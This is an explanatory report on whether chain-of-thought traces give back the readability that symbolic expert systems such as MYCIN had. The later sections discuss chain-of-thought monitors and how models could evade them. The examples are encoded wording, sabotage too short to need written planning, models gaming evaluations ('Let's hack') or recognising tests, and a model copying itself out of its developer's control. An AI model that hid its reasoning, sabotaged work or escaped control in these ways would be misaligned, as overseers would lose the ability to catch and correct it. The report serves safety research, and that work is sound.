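# Do Written Reasoning Traces Restore the Readability of Symbolic AI?

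## What did AI lose when it moved from symbols to neural networks?

Symbolic AI programs reason by applying explicit, human-written rules to named symbols. They dominated the early decades of artificial intelligence, and the best known were expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program that could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Neural networks, which underlie nearly all leading AI systems today, instead do arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, which a training process adjusts to correct the network's errors on examples. Nobody writes the rules a network follows, and in general nobody can read them off after training. Since about 2024, developers have built networks, known as reasoning models, that write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. Some researchers think this text partly restores the readability that symbolic programs had.

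The field had good reasons to move to neural networks. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of work that combines the two approaches, describes early symbolic systems as transparent but brittle, and hard to scale to complex, noisy settings. Most could not learn from raw images or text. Neural networks can, but what they learn is spread across millions or even trillions of numbers, and no line of the program contains any particular piece of it.

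### One task, done both ways

A 32-year-old woman, thirty weeks pregnant, comes in with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The doctor can ask about only one more symptom. Which should it be?

A symbolic program could settle the matter with two rules, written here for illustration:

```
IF pregnant AND blood_pressure = high THEN suspect preeclampsia
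IF suspect preeclampsia THEN ask about visual disturbances
```

Preeclampsia is a dangerous disorder of pregnancy, and high blood pressure is its main sign. The program compares the first rule with the patient's record, finds both conditions met, and adds "suspect preeclampsia" to the record. That entry triggers the second rule. A doctor who wants to know why the program asked its question can read the same two lines that the program ran. If she thinks the first rule is too crude, she can change it, and she knows in advance which patients the change will affect.

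Reading a program can also expose a mistake before it affects anyone. One toy example in the review by Stan and colleagues is a program that starts a score at zero, adds two points for fever and one for cough, and returns a positive result if the score is at least two. A reader can quickly see, without any patient data, that cough never changes the result, because fever alone reaches the threshold and cough alone does not.

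The pregnant patient comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave her case to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model preferred the same question, about visual disturbances, but as a neural network it contains no rule to look up. It has weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network affects the next, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

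To see what had happened, the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate the first. It contained 30 million "features", units that often respond to one concept a person can name. Features for pregnancy, followed by features for high blood pressure, activated a group of features for preeclampsia, although the word does not appear in the question. That group raised the probability of asking about vision. A group for disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder was also active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model, its top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the rival diagnosis.

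So something like the two rules was at work inside the network. The intermediate conclusion existed, and the answer depended on it, but it could no longer be read just by opening a file, as it could in the symbolic program. Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case, and they report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those successes, it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

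### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most leading models are transformers, in which each layer uses an attention step to move information between positions in the text, then a block of artificial neurons to rework the information at each position. The vectors inside the network are its hidden state, and they cannot be read directly as text. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. The system adds that token to the text and runs the stack again for the next. In the medical example, the model made the step to preeclampsia in its hidden state, before it had written the first word of its reply.

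In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model produces whole answers, a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from automatically checking whether the answer is right.

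A chain of thought is the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then gave three points in support. A reasoning system first went through the clues, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, found that height and drowning have little to do with pencils or candles, and answered "coffee bean".

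Both systems produced what looks like step-by-step reasoning, but in a different order. The first chose the sugar cube and then defended the choice. Because a model writes its tokens in sequence, the defence could not have influenced the choice. The second system compared the pencil, bean and candle before it answered, so every later forward pass could draw on that comparison.

Any language model can produce a chain of thought if a user asks for one. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long ones by default. Latent reasoning, informally called "neuralese", is multi-step reasoning that stays in the model's hidden states and never becomes text. The preeclampsia inference is a short example, and researchers are experimenting with designs that could allow much longer ones.

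### Why readable reasons matter for safety

Someone deciding whether to trust a system can examine what it does or how it does it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these behavioural and mechanistic interpretability. Checking how the two-rule program works takes a few seconds, but checking how a network works is a research project. In practice, people therefore mostly check networks by giving them inputs and judging the outputs.

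One trouble with this is that the same behaviour can have very different reasons. The philosopher Chalmers gives the example of a system that handles loans. It might represent the fact that lenders often refuse members of a certain group, or it might have their refusal as a goal. Both could produce the same decisions for a while, but only the second is a reason to switch the system off. Knowing which concepts are active inside the system isn't enough either. A network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A checker needs to know the whole proposition and whether the system treats it as a fact or as a goal. This question rarely arises with a conventional rule-based planner, because it stores its facts and goals in separate, labelled places.

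Tests of behaviour also assume that a system will act in use as it does under test. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment and find loopholes in evaluations. Designers can try to make tests more realistic, but passing a test is weaker evidence of how a system will act in use if the system can recognise tests.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a neural network with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves. The forum essay *limits to legibility* points out that the tree search is naturally legible because its argument is just a sequence of board positions. The neural network offers no such sequence. The program's 37th move in one game astonished experts, and Stan and colleagues recount that David Silver of DeepMind admitted to having "no insight" into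 the choice until much later analysis. Such a delay would be more worrying in a system that can move money or change software, because the damage might be done before the analysis.

### The claim and the worry

This report examines the claim that written reasoning restores part of what was lost. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by some forty researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, is the best-known statement of that claim. It argues that because a transformer's forward pass has a fixed number of layers, a long enough series of dependent steps has to go through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory. Models tend to use that memory roughly as people use language, because their pretraining data is largely human writing. On hard tasks, then, some of the reasoning has to appear in the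 text, and by default people can understand it.

When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, it puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought to look respectable. The chain may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Researchers have caught models writing phrases like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a task. A second program, called a monitor, can read the chain and flag such passages.

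This claim is modest, since Korbak and colleagues describe chains of thought as incomplete representations of the reasoning and recommend monitoring them as one safety layer among several. In a talk based on the paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak attributed the benefit to luck, saying developers happened to end up with models that learned natural language first and then learned to reason in it.

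Chains of thought became readable by luck, and they could lose that readability by accident too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls monitoring them valuable but fragile, a capability that later development choices could easily remove. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways this might happen. Heavier reinforcement learning could make the text less legible, because correct answers are rewarded whether or not a person can follow the reasoning. Developers might train models to write chains that look harmless, whether or not the underlying reasoning is. Or they might adopt designs that reason in hidden states without needing to write the steps down. If the reasoning no longer appeared in text, the people who check AI systems would lose readable reasons again, as they did when AI moved from symbols to neural networks.

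### Four tests of legibility

Whether the claim holds depends on what "readable" has to include. Legibility here means the degree to which a person can follow how a system reached a result. A trace, the record of steps that the person sees, can succeed at one part of this and fail at another. A network's hidden states, for instance, produce its answer and together leave nothing out, but they are useless to a human reader. A fluent explanation can be easy to follow but omit steps or describe steps that did not produce the answer. Four tests distinguish these properties.

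A trace is *readable* if a person who knows the subject can follow its steps. The rule "if the patient is over 60 and smokes, then the risk is high" is readable, but a rule with two hundred conditions and variables named x1 to x200 is not, even though both are symbolic. Stan and colleagues likewise warn that symbolic form alone does not guarantee that people will understand it.

It is *operative* if the steps it shows are the ones that produce the result. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. The researchers' analysis of the network instead found two parallel paths, one that estimated a sum near 92 and another that worked out that the last digit must be 5. Claude's explanation is readable and its arithmetic is correct, but the researchers found no sign of that calculation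 in the network. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and Korbak and colleagues suggest checking it directly by altering the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

A *complete* trace omits no step that determined the answer. In another experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model had to find the cosine of 23423 and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, which it had computed internally by dividing the user's 4 by 5. A reader who saw only a cosine and a multiplication would miss the division that determined the answer.

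Finally, a trace is *constant in meaning* if its words keep their ordinary sense from one use to the next. In the fever-and-cough program, "fever" refers to the same stored value wherever it occurs. Nothing forces a language model to use words this consistently, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that one could in principle use tokens with entirely different meanings that people cannot decode. If a model came to write "check the weather" whenever it was about to search for the answer key to a test, a monitor reading the full trace would see nothing wrong.

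## How much could people really read in a symbolic program?

The medical program MYCIN is a good system for trying the four tests because its builders at Stanford University designed it to explain itself and documented in detail how it did so. Doctors gave it information about a patient with an infection, and it worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended antibiotics. It had 200 rules in the mid-1970s and almost 500 by 1978. The fullest account is *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe.

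### From a rule to a diagnosis

One of MYCIN's rules, number 009, amounts to this:

```
IF   the organism is gram-negative AND round
THEN it is Neisseria   (certainty 0.8)
```

"Gram-negative" is a result of a standard staining test, and *Neisseria* is a group of bacteria that includes a common cause of meningitis. Inside the program, the first condition is the expression `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`, which few doctors could have read. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how MYCIN turned such expressions into English. The programmers built every rule from 60 basic components and gave each component an English template with blanks, which MYCIN filled in from the rule. The English therefore came from the same expression that the program ran, and nobody had to write a separate description for a new rule.

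MYCIN reasoned backwards, from what it needed to know to the facts that would settle it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* follows the first steps of a consultation. The program starts with a top rule whose first condition is that the patient has an organism that needs treatment. To test that condition, it looks up the rules that could establish it and finds Rule 090, under which organisms associated with significant disease need treatment. It then has to find out whether the organism is significant. Under Rule 038, it probably is if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can work out where the sample came from, so MYCIN asks the doctor.

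Programmers call this method backward chaining. It gives nearly every question a purpose, since the program asks only when some rule needs the answer. (The exceptions were a few basic questions that MYCIN always asked early, because doctors found it annoying when they came late.)

Each conclusion had a certainty factor, a number from −1 for disproved to 1 for certain. A set of conditions counted only as strongly as its weakest member. In one of Shortliffe's examples, three conditions have certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so the set gets 0.6. The rule's own strength is 0.8, and the conclusion therefore gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors X and Y, MYCIN combined them as

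X + Y(1 − X)

With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8, a calculation a doctor could redo on paper. The second rule removes half the doubt that the first one left, and the order of the rules doesn't matter.

### Asking WHY and HOW

Whenever MYCIN displayed a question, the doctor could type WHY instead of answering. Scott and colleagues print a session in which one question is whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The reply to WHY states that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then lists what the program has already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. The rest of Rule 037 follows. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY displays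 a rule for the next goal up, which uses the category to work out the organism's identity.

The HOW command moves down the chain of reasoning. When the doctor asks how MYCIN reached its conclusion about the oxygen, it cites Rule 027 and gives the certainty. When the doctor asks how it got the stain result, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

MYCIN produced its explanations from a record of its execution, so it didn't need to reflect on its own reasoning. Its developers called this record a history tree. Each node was a goal, stored with the questions MYCIN had asked, the rules it had tried, and the condition that had made any rule fail. WHY printed the goal above the current one and the rule that linked them, and HOW printed what lay below. After the consultation, the program answered further questions by choosing a sentence template and filling in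 its blanks from the tree.

MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. If a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it could reply that only Rule 033 might have led to that conclusion, and that it had never tried the rule because the rule requires a round organism and this one was a rod. If a doctor asked why MYCIN had not concluded that the organism was *E. coli*, when in fact it had, the program explained how it had reached that conclusion. MYCIN's explanations could draw only on the tree and the rules, so it could not fit them to a user's suggestion the way Claude 3.5 Haiku did in the cosine example.

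### What the rules left out

So the common belief that expert systems were transparent has a solid basis. It became harder to defend when William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He built a tutoring program called GUIDON around them, assuming that rules from experts would make sense to learners. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 paper, Clancey reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

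His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contained none of this, so a student who asked for the reason could get only the rule. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell when to break it, whereas a doctor who knows the reason can decide to risk blackened teeth when the infection might kill the child.

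Clancey found that doctors often could not say why a rule they believed and followed was correct, or justified it so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had gone through. The tetracycline rule omits nothing that the program computed, and perhaps nothing that the doctor consciously thought when applying it. MYCIN's trace could therefore show fully how the program reached a conclusion without giving any reason to believe it, and people who check AI systems usually want both.

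The rules were also unclear about strategy. MYCIN tried the relevant rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. As a result, it might ask about alcoholism before steroids, and a student could reasonably mistake this for a lesson in what to consider first. But the order of conditions *within* a rule often did reflect medical strategy, such as establishing that the patient has meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial. A reader could not tell from the rules which orders were deliberate. The rule about alcoholism also requires the patient to be over 17 because its author assumed that children are not alcoholics, but a reader could mistake this for a medical finding about adults.

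Researchers tried to put the missing material back. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) described a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and fitted its explanations to the user. William Swartout's XPLAIN, which he built at MIT and published in 1983, went further. Swartout had an automatic programmer derive a program for advising on doses of the heart drug digitalis from a model of the medical facts and a set of general principles, instead of taking finished rules from an expert. XPLAIN kept a record of that derivation, so it could justify a question about the patient's calcium level by explaining that high calcium makes dangerous heart rhythms more likely with digitalis. A replay of the finished program would have shown only that it checked calcium. XPLAIN still could not justify the facts and principles that Swartout had given it.

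Clancey rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which stored strategy separately from medical facts. Recovering what various conditions were for took many hours with the people who had written the rules. But he did not think every diagnostic rule should be replaced with a causal account of the disease. Doctors mostly cannot confirm how a bacterium travelled through the body. They go directly from the evidence to a diagnosis and use the causal story afterwards to check that everything fits. Clancey suspected that one set of rules could not serve both as an efficient method of diagnosis and as a model of disease. If he was right, some of the reasons were missing because experts diagnose without them, and they would have been missing in any notation.

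### What a name promises

A reader of MYCIN's rules also relies on the names in them. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised his colleagues for using labels that overstated what their programs could do. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands something.

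The essay *Truly Part of You* quotes another version of the test. Suppose a program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, the program works exactly as before, but it now records that happiness is a G1073 and no longer appears to contain any knowledge about happiness.

MYCIN's Rule 009 would come out like this:

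```
IF   G0412 of X is G0031 AND G0087 of X is G0550
THEN G0019 of X is G0733   (certainty 0.8)
```

The names in a rule make it readable to a doctor, but their meanings play no part in the inference. If the names were consistently replaced with arbitrary symbols, the program would draw the same inferences with the same certainties, and no doctor could follow them.

This doesn't make MYCIN's names misleading. Unlike HAPPINESS, "gram-negative" is tied to something outside the program, because a laboratory stains a sample and a doctor types in the result. The names of bacteria are also tied to something outside it, the drugs that MYCIN recommends. The names most at risk of misleading a reader are those in the middle of a chain of reasoning, which only other rules set and use. Clancey gives the example of "significance", which over time came to cover both evidence of infection and the fact that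 a culture was not contaminated. MYCIN's advice stayed correct, since a rule's author needed only to influence the right quantity. But a doctor who read that an organism was significant could no longer be sure what the program had established.

Even people who knew the program well could read too much into it. In the 1970s Clancey labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He later called the label fatuous and thought it more accurate to describe the rules as the team's representations of what three named doctors knew.

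### Thousands of rules

MYCIN was small compared with XCON, originally called R1, a commercial system that Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed and how they fitted together. In 1987, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed well, but it was becoming steadily harder to change.

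According to *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, the report version of Clancey's paper, MYCIN's designers wanted a simple, uniform rule format partly because it would be easy to modify. Shortliffe explains that adding a rule was easy because the program automatically filed it under the quantity it drew conclusions about, so nobody had to specify how it related to the others. But the text of a rule doesn't show which other rules it will affect. There are about 125,000 pairs among 500 rules, and about 19 million among 6,200. Most pairs never interact, but someone who edits a rule needs to know which ones do.

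So a person may be able to read every rule in a program and still not know what it will do. In the previous section's fever-and-cough program, a reader could see at a glance that cough never mattered. With 6,200 rules, a reader would probably have to discover that by running the program on many cases, which is how people check neural networks.

### Would a more capable symbolic system be readable?

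Modern language models cover far more subjects than XCON did. A symbolic system that covered as many might be no easier to understand than a language model. The LessWrong post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, gives the main argument for this view. Its title refers to a common complaint that neural networks are just enormous tables of numbers that nobody can read.

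The post begins by observing that every generally intelligent system so far, including every clever animal, has consisted of a huge number of simple connected units. Engineers spent decades writing specialised programs for vision, speech and translation, and neural networks overtook those programs within a few years. 1a3orn admits that this doesn't prove intelligence has to work this way. But if it does, matrices are good news compared with brains, because they are easier to study. A digital network does its arithmetic in an orderly sequence, and researchers can copy it and inspect any number in it. In a brain, cells fire at different times, and measuring the strength of even one connection may take a lot of work.

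People write about nearly everything, and a model that predicts their writing as well as GPT-4 does has to represent much of it. 1a3orn therefore expects any machine learning model that did this to be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its internal form.

Strictly, that claim is about models that learn, and people wrote MYCIN's rules by hand. A hand-written system might be an exception, but nobody has managed to write one with a comparable range, and XCON was difficult to maintain even though it only configured computers. If a learning algorithm produced the rules, it would not automatically give its intermediate symbols helpful English names. Names like McDermott's G0034 would then be normal in the program, rather than something a disciplined programmer substitutes as a test.

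The argument seems largely right about readability, though it is a prediction about systems that don't exist. It may also underestimate how much the way knowledge is written down affects readability. NEOMYCIN made the strategy in MYCIN's rules explicit without removing any medical knowledge. Some of the difficulty in reading MYCIN therefore came from how its rules were written, and better notation removed it.

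The best defense of symbolic systems is that even if nobody could read the whole program, its trace would still be exact and checkable. To audit one diagnosis, a doctor needs only the few rules that contributed to it, not all 500. A simple second program could confirm that each step follows from the rule it cites. The doctor could delete a rule she distrusts and run the case again.

MYCIN's record is exact, but it also helps readers by excluding the many rules that are irrelevant to a question. Engineers could log every multiplication in a neural network and repeat it exactly, but the log would be almost useless to a reader, because so many of the numbers have some influence on the answer that it would exclude hardly anything. In one MYCIN session that Scott and colleagues print, the user asks how the program used the organism's need for oxygen. MYCIN lists three rules that used it, five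 that failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but did not succeed, so the reader can ignore every other rule when considering that question.

An auditor could trace which inputs a symbolic program used even if most of its symbols were replaced with meaningless names. Suppose a lending program had a million rules, and only its inputs and outputs had meaningful labels. If its record was as complete as MYCIN's, an auditor could still establish that a particular refusal did not draw on the applicant's stated age. She might not know what the intermediate steps represented, and some of them might stand in for age indirectly.

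The reply doesn't guarantee that the trace would be short. If each decision used a hundred thousand rules, no person could follow the trace, even though a machine could check it. Nobody knows whether a system with the range of GPT-4 could answer ordinary questions in a few dozen symbolic steps.

### Scoring symbolic systems on the four tests

A small symbolic system like MYCIN is readable, at least for a user who knows some medicine. Such systems become harder to read as the number of rules grows, and harder still if the symbols have no helpful names.

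Symbolic systems do best on *operative*, because the rules in the trace are the rules that produced the result. MYCIN had one small weakness here, which was that it could read its own rules but not its interpreter, the part of the program that decided when to try them. Scott and colleagues explain that the programmers instead built their knowledge of the interpreter into the explanation routines by hand. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating those routines, MYCIN could have given a false reason for skipping a rule. A programmer could have found and fixed that error by reading both pieces of code.

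MYCIN's trace was *complete* in the sense of the test. The history tree recorded every rule that the program tried and why any of them failed, so it omitted no step that determined the answer. It left out the medical reasons behind the rules, which matter to a doctor deciding whether to trust the advice. But those reasons were not in the program either, so it could not have used them to reach its answer.

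MYCIN's trace is only partly *constant in meaning*, even though its symbols are fixed. When MYCIN tests whether an organism "is" streptococcus, the condition holds if the certainty is above 0.2. In one of Shortliffe's examples, an organism with a certainty of 0.7 for streptococcus and 0.3 for staphylococcus passes both tests, although it can't be both. The certainty factors are also ambiguous, because according to Clancey those in causal rules generally mix how likely a diagnosis is with how important it is to consider when choosing treatment. The meaning of "significance" also changed as the rules grew. Still, the cut-off of 0.2 is written into the program and applies in every consultation, so a doctor who has learned what "is" means in MYCIN can rely on it the next time.

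## Why do language models reason in readable text at all?

MYCIN kept its history tree so that it could explain its reasoning to doctors, whereas language models came to write out their steps because doing so improved their answers. Readability was mostly a side benefit, although a few people saw its value early.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known language model in 2021, struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, blamed this partly on how people used such models. A model that has to answer at once puts a hard sum through the same number of layers as an easy one. The researchers left the network's design alone and changed the task, training models to write the steps of schoolbook addition into a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, with labels added here, the steps are:

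```
still to add: 2 9 + 5 7    answer so far: none    carry: 0
still to add: 2 + 5        answer so far: 6       carry: 1
still to add: nothing      answer so far: 8 6     carry: 0
```

In the earlier example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 only after it had answered. Here the model writes the carry before the digit that depends on it.

Nye and colleagues trained their models on sums of up to eight digits. Without a scratchpad, even the largest model they tried on this task failed to learn addition. With a scratchpad, models above a certain size succeeded and partly generalized to sums of nine and ten digits, which were not in the training data.

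The same researchers also trained a model to predict the output of short Python programs by writing down each line the program would run and the value of every variable after it. On one set of artificial programs, this raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%. One of the first written traces was therefore an imitation of a symbolic program's trace, though unlike a real execution record, it could contain wrong lines. The method also needed many examples. When the researchers had only 374 human-written tasks to train on, the model with the scratchpad got 5% right, compared with 10% for the model without it.

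In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a model could write useful steps without special training. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their method, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user includes a worked example in the prompt and the model works through the new question in the same way. In one such example, the solution begins by noting that Roger started with five balls. The model's text is looser than a scratchpad, which *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a workspace that stores earlier results for later steps to reuse.

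Other researchers soon found that the prompt "let's think step by step" was often enough without a worked example. Even examples with incorrect reasoning helped. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes these findings as a sign that writing the steps matters at least as much as any hints in the examples.

Reasoning models followed from 2024, and Korbak and colleagues point out a difference between their chains of thought and prompted ones that matters for safety. When an ordinary model writes out its steps, the steps are part of its output, so training it to sound helpful and harmless affects them too. If reinforcement learning rewards only a reasoning model's final answers, its chain of thought is mostly free of this pressure.

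### Why a long calculation has to be written down

Information in a transformer moves up through the layers. Each layer uses what the layer below it produced, both at the current position in the text and at earlier positions. Later forward passes can therefore use old hidden states, but layer 10 can never use what layer 50 produced, even at an earlier position. In a network with 50 layers, a chain of dependent steps can pass through at most 50 layers unless it goes through the text. Writing a token lets the chain continue, because the top layer's output determines the token, which the system then feeds into the bottom layer.

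Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone gives twenty instructions for rearranging them. To find out which cup ends up first, most people would keep track like this:

```
start                          A B C D E
swap the first two             B A C D E
move the last to the front     E B A C D
reverse the last three         E B D C A
```

Each line depends only on the line above it and one instruction, so a model that writes these lines has to work out just one rearrangement at a time, however long the list is. A model that answers at once must fit all twenty into its layers. It could use fewer layers by combining neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes five rounds for twenty instructions. But longer lists need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

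Some long tasks don't have this problem. If the instructions were twenty numbers to add to a total, a network could in principle add them all at once, because their order makes no difference. Theorists use the name TC⁰ for problems that a fixed number of parallel rounds can solve, however long the input is. TC⁰ includes addition but probably not rearranging five objects, though nobody has proved that it excludes the latter.

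Without a chain of thought, a standard transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed that how much a chain of thought helps depends on how many steps the model can write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (perhaps ten steps for a thousand tokens), the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow any procedure that reads the input once and keeps track of a fixed number of possible situations. Tracking the cups is such a procedure, since five cups have only 120 possible orders. If the number of steps can grow polynomially, such as with the square or cube of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

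Li and colleagues proved a related result by treating each written token as the output of one logic gate, the simplest component of a computer circuit. To produce the next token, the model looks up the next gate's inputs among the earlier tokens and combines them. With enough steps, a shallow transformer can therefore imitate a circuit of any depth.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the cup problem, in the form of shuffles of five numbers. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. With written steps, even networks with few layers did well. To check whether the steps had simply given the networks more information to learn from, they trained other networks to predict the intermediate arrangements but did not let them read their predictions back in. Those networks could not solve the task well.

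These proofs depend on widely held but unproven conjectures, and they concern what a transformer with ideal weights could do on inputs of any length. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰. But a large network might have enough layers to handle a list as short as twenty cups.

Trained models have often fallen well short of the theoretical limit. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total for a sequence of words. A network could in principle do this in parallel, yet DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning. Its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 steps, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. Newer models may do better without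 writing, but these results suggest that models need to write much sooner in practice than the theory requires.

Researchers disagree about whether the content of the written steps matters or whether writing enough tokens is sufficient. Wei and colleagues had a model write only dots, as many as a solution would need, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues explain that a row of dots doesn't carry any intermediate result back to the bottom layer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning, instead holds that extra tokens provide useful depth whatever they mean. It describes an experiment in which researchers replaced written steps with placeholders and could still recover the missing steps from the model's deeper layers.

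I think these findings are compatible.

Extra tokens of any kind let a network do more computation in parallel, and some networks evidently use them this way. But filler tokens, such as a row of identical dots, don't let a network carry out a longer chain of dependent steps, because they feed no intermediate results back into it.

### Why people can read it

None of this requires the text to be in English. The small transformers that Li and colleagues trained had never seen human writing, and they learned to write strings of symbols the researchers had designed. Any tokens can serve as memory if the model can use them later.

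Korbak and colleagues attribute the readable English to a "natural language prior" that models acquire in pretraining. By the time a developer starts rewarding correct answers, the model has already learned from human writing how words such as "therefore" and "remainder" relate to other words, so its first attempts at long reasoning resemble a person's worked solution. Reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely, and an invented code is unnecessary if ordinary language already works. This explains why reasoning starts in ordinary language, but it is a weaker explanation of why reasoning should stay there.

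The argument from the need for memory and the argument from pretraining are together called the externalized reasoning property. Because models need memory, we can expect them to use at least some of what they write in the trace. Pretraining gives us reason to expect that the trace will be readable and that its words will keep the same meanings. Neither argument gives us reason to expect the trace to include all of the model's reasoning.

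### Having to write and tending to write

Models also write out reasoning that they don't need. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a test in which models without a built-in reasoning phase could write at most 32 tokens per question. They still got 68–95% right on MMLU and ARC, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. If one of these models wrote a page of reasoning before answering such a question, the reasoning might be sensible, but the model could often have answered without it.

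Korbak and colleagues call these two cases the *necessity* and the *propensity* to think out loud. The distinction affects how much an overseer can conclude from an innocent-looking chain of thought. Suppose a model maintains a company's software, and a monitor finds nothing suspicious in its reasoning. If sabotage would take pages of planning, and the model cannot plan that far without writing, the lack of a visible plan is good evidence that there is no plan. But the model could choose a single wrong digit within a forward pass, so if that is all the sabotage requires, the innocent-looking text is only weak evidence. Catching a chain of thought that openly mentions sabotage is useful in both cases.

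Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst risks probably require long reasoning. One of their examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control, which would take planning and care to avoid detection. But they leave open whether the most serious harms in general require long reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku inferred preeclampsia without writing anything, and a harmful inference of the same length would not have to appear in the text either.

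Even when a task requires writing, the model may write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. It might need two hundred lines to work out how to rebuild a payment system, but it could decide to leave a flaw in the system without writing anything down.

A propensity is also easier to lose than a necessity. A model might learn that someone is monitoring its reasoning, or a developer might penalise long chains to save money and so teach the model to skip steps. But necessity covers fewer tasks as models become able to do more in their hidden states, an ability researchers have begun to measure. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the misbehaviour that monitors have caught so far was visible through necessity and how much through propensity. This makes the successes hard to extrapolate, because if the models that wrote "Let's hack" could have cheated just as well without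 writing out their reasoning, a later model might do so.

### Safety proposals before reasoning models

Some safety researchers proposed using written reasoning for oversight well before reasoning models existed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project within weeks of *Show Your Work*. MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce visible thoughts would make the models easier to understand.

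MIRI chose text adventure games as the test. A player types an action, and the model, acting as game master, describes what happens next. MIRI wanted human authors to write such games along with the thoughts behind every step. In its sample, the player hears a shout at a school of magic. In the thoughts, a hot-tempered fire mage is shouting at a zombie, and the player's roommate recognises her voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate then says he hopes she isn't about to set the school on fire.

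The thoughts had to help produce the story, which MIRI explicitly distinguished from explaining it afterwards. MIRI hoped that an untrained observer could use the thoughts to predict what would happen next. It also hoped that people could change the story by editing the thoughts, which is close to the test of whether a trace is operative.

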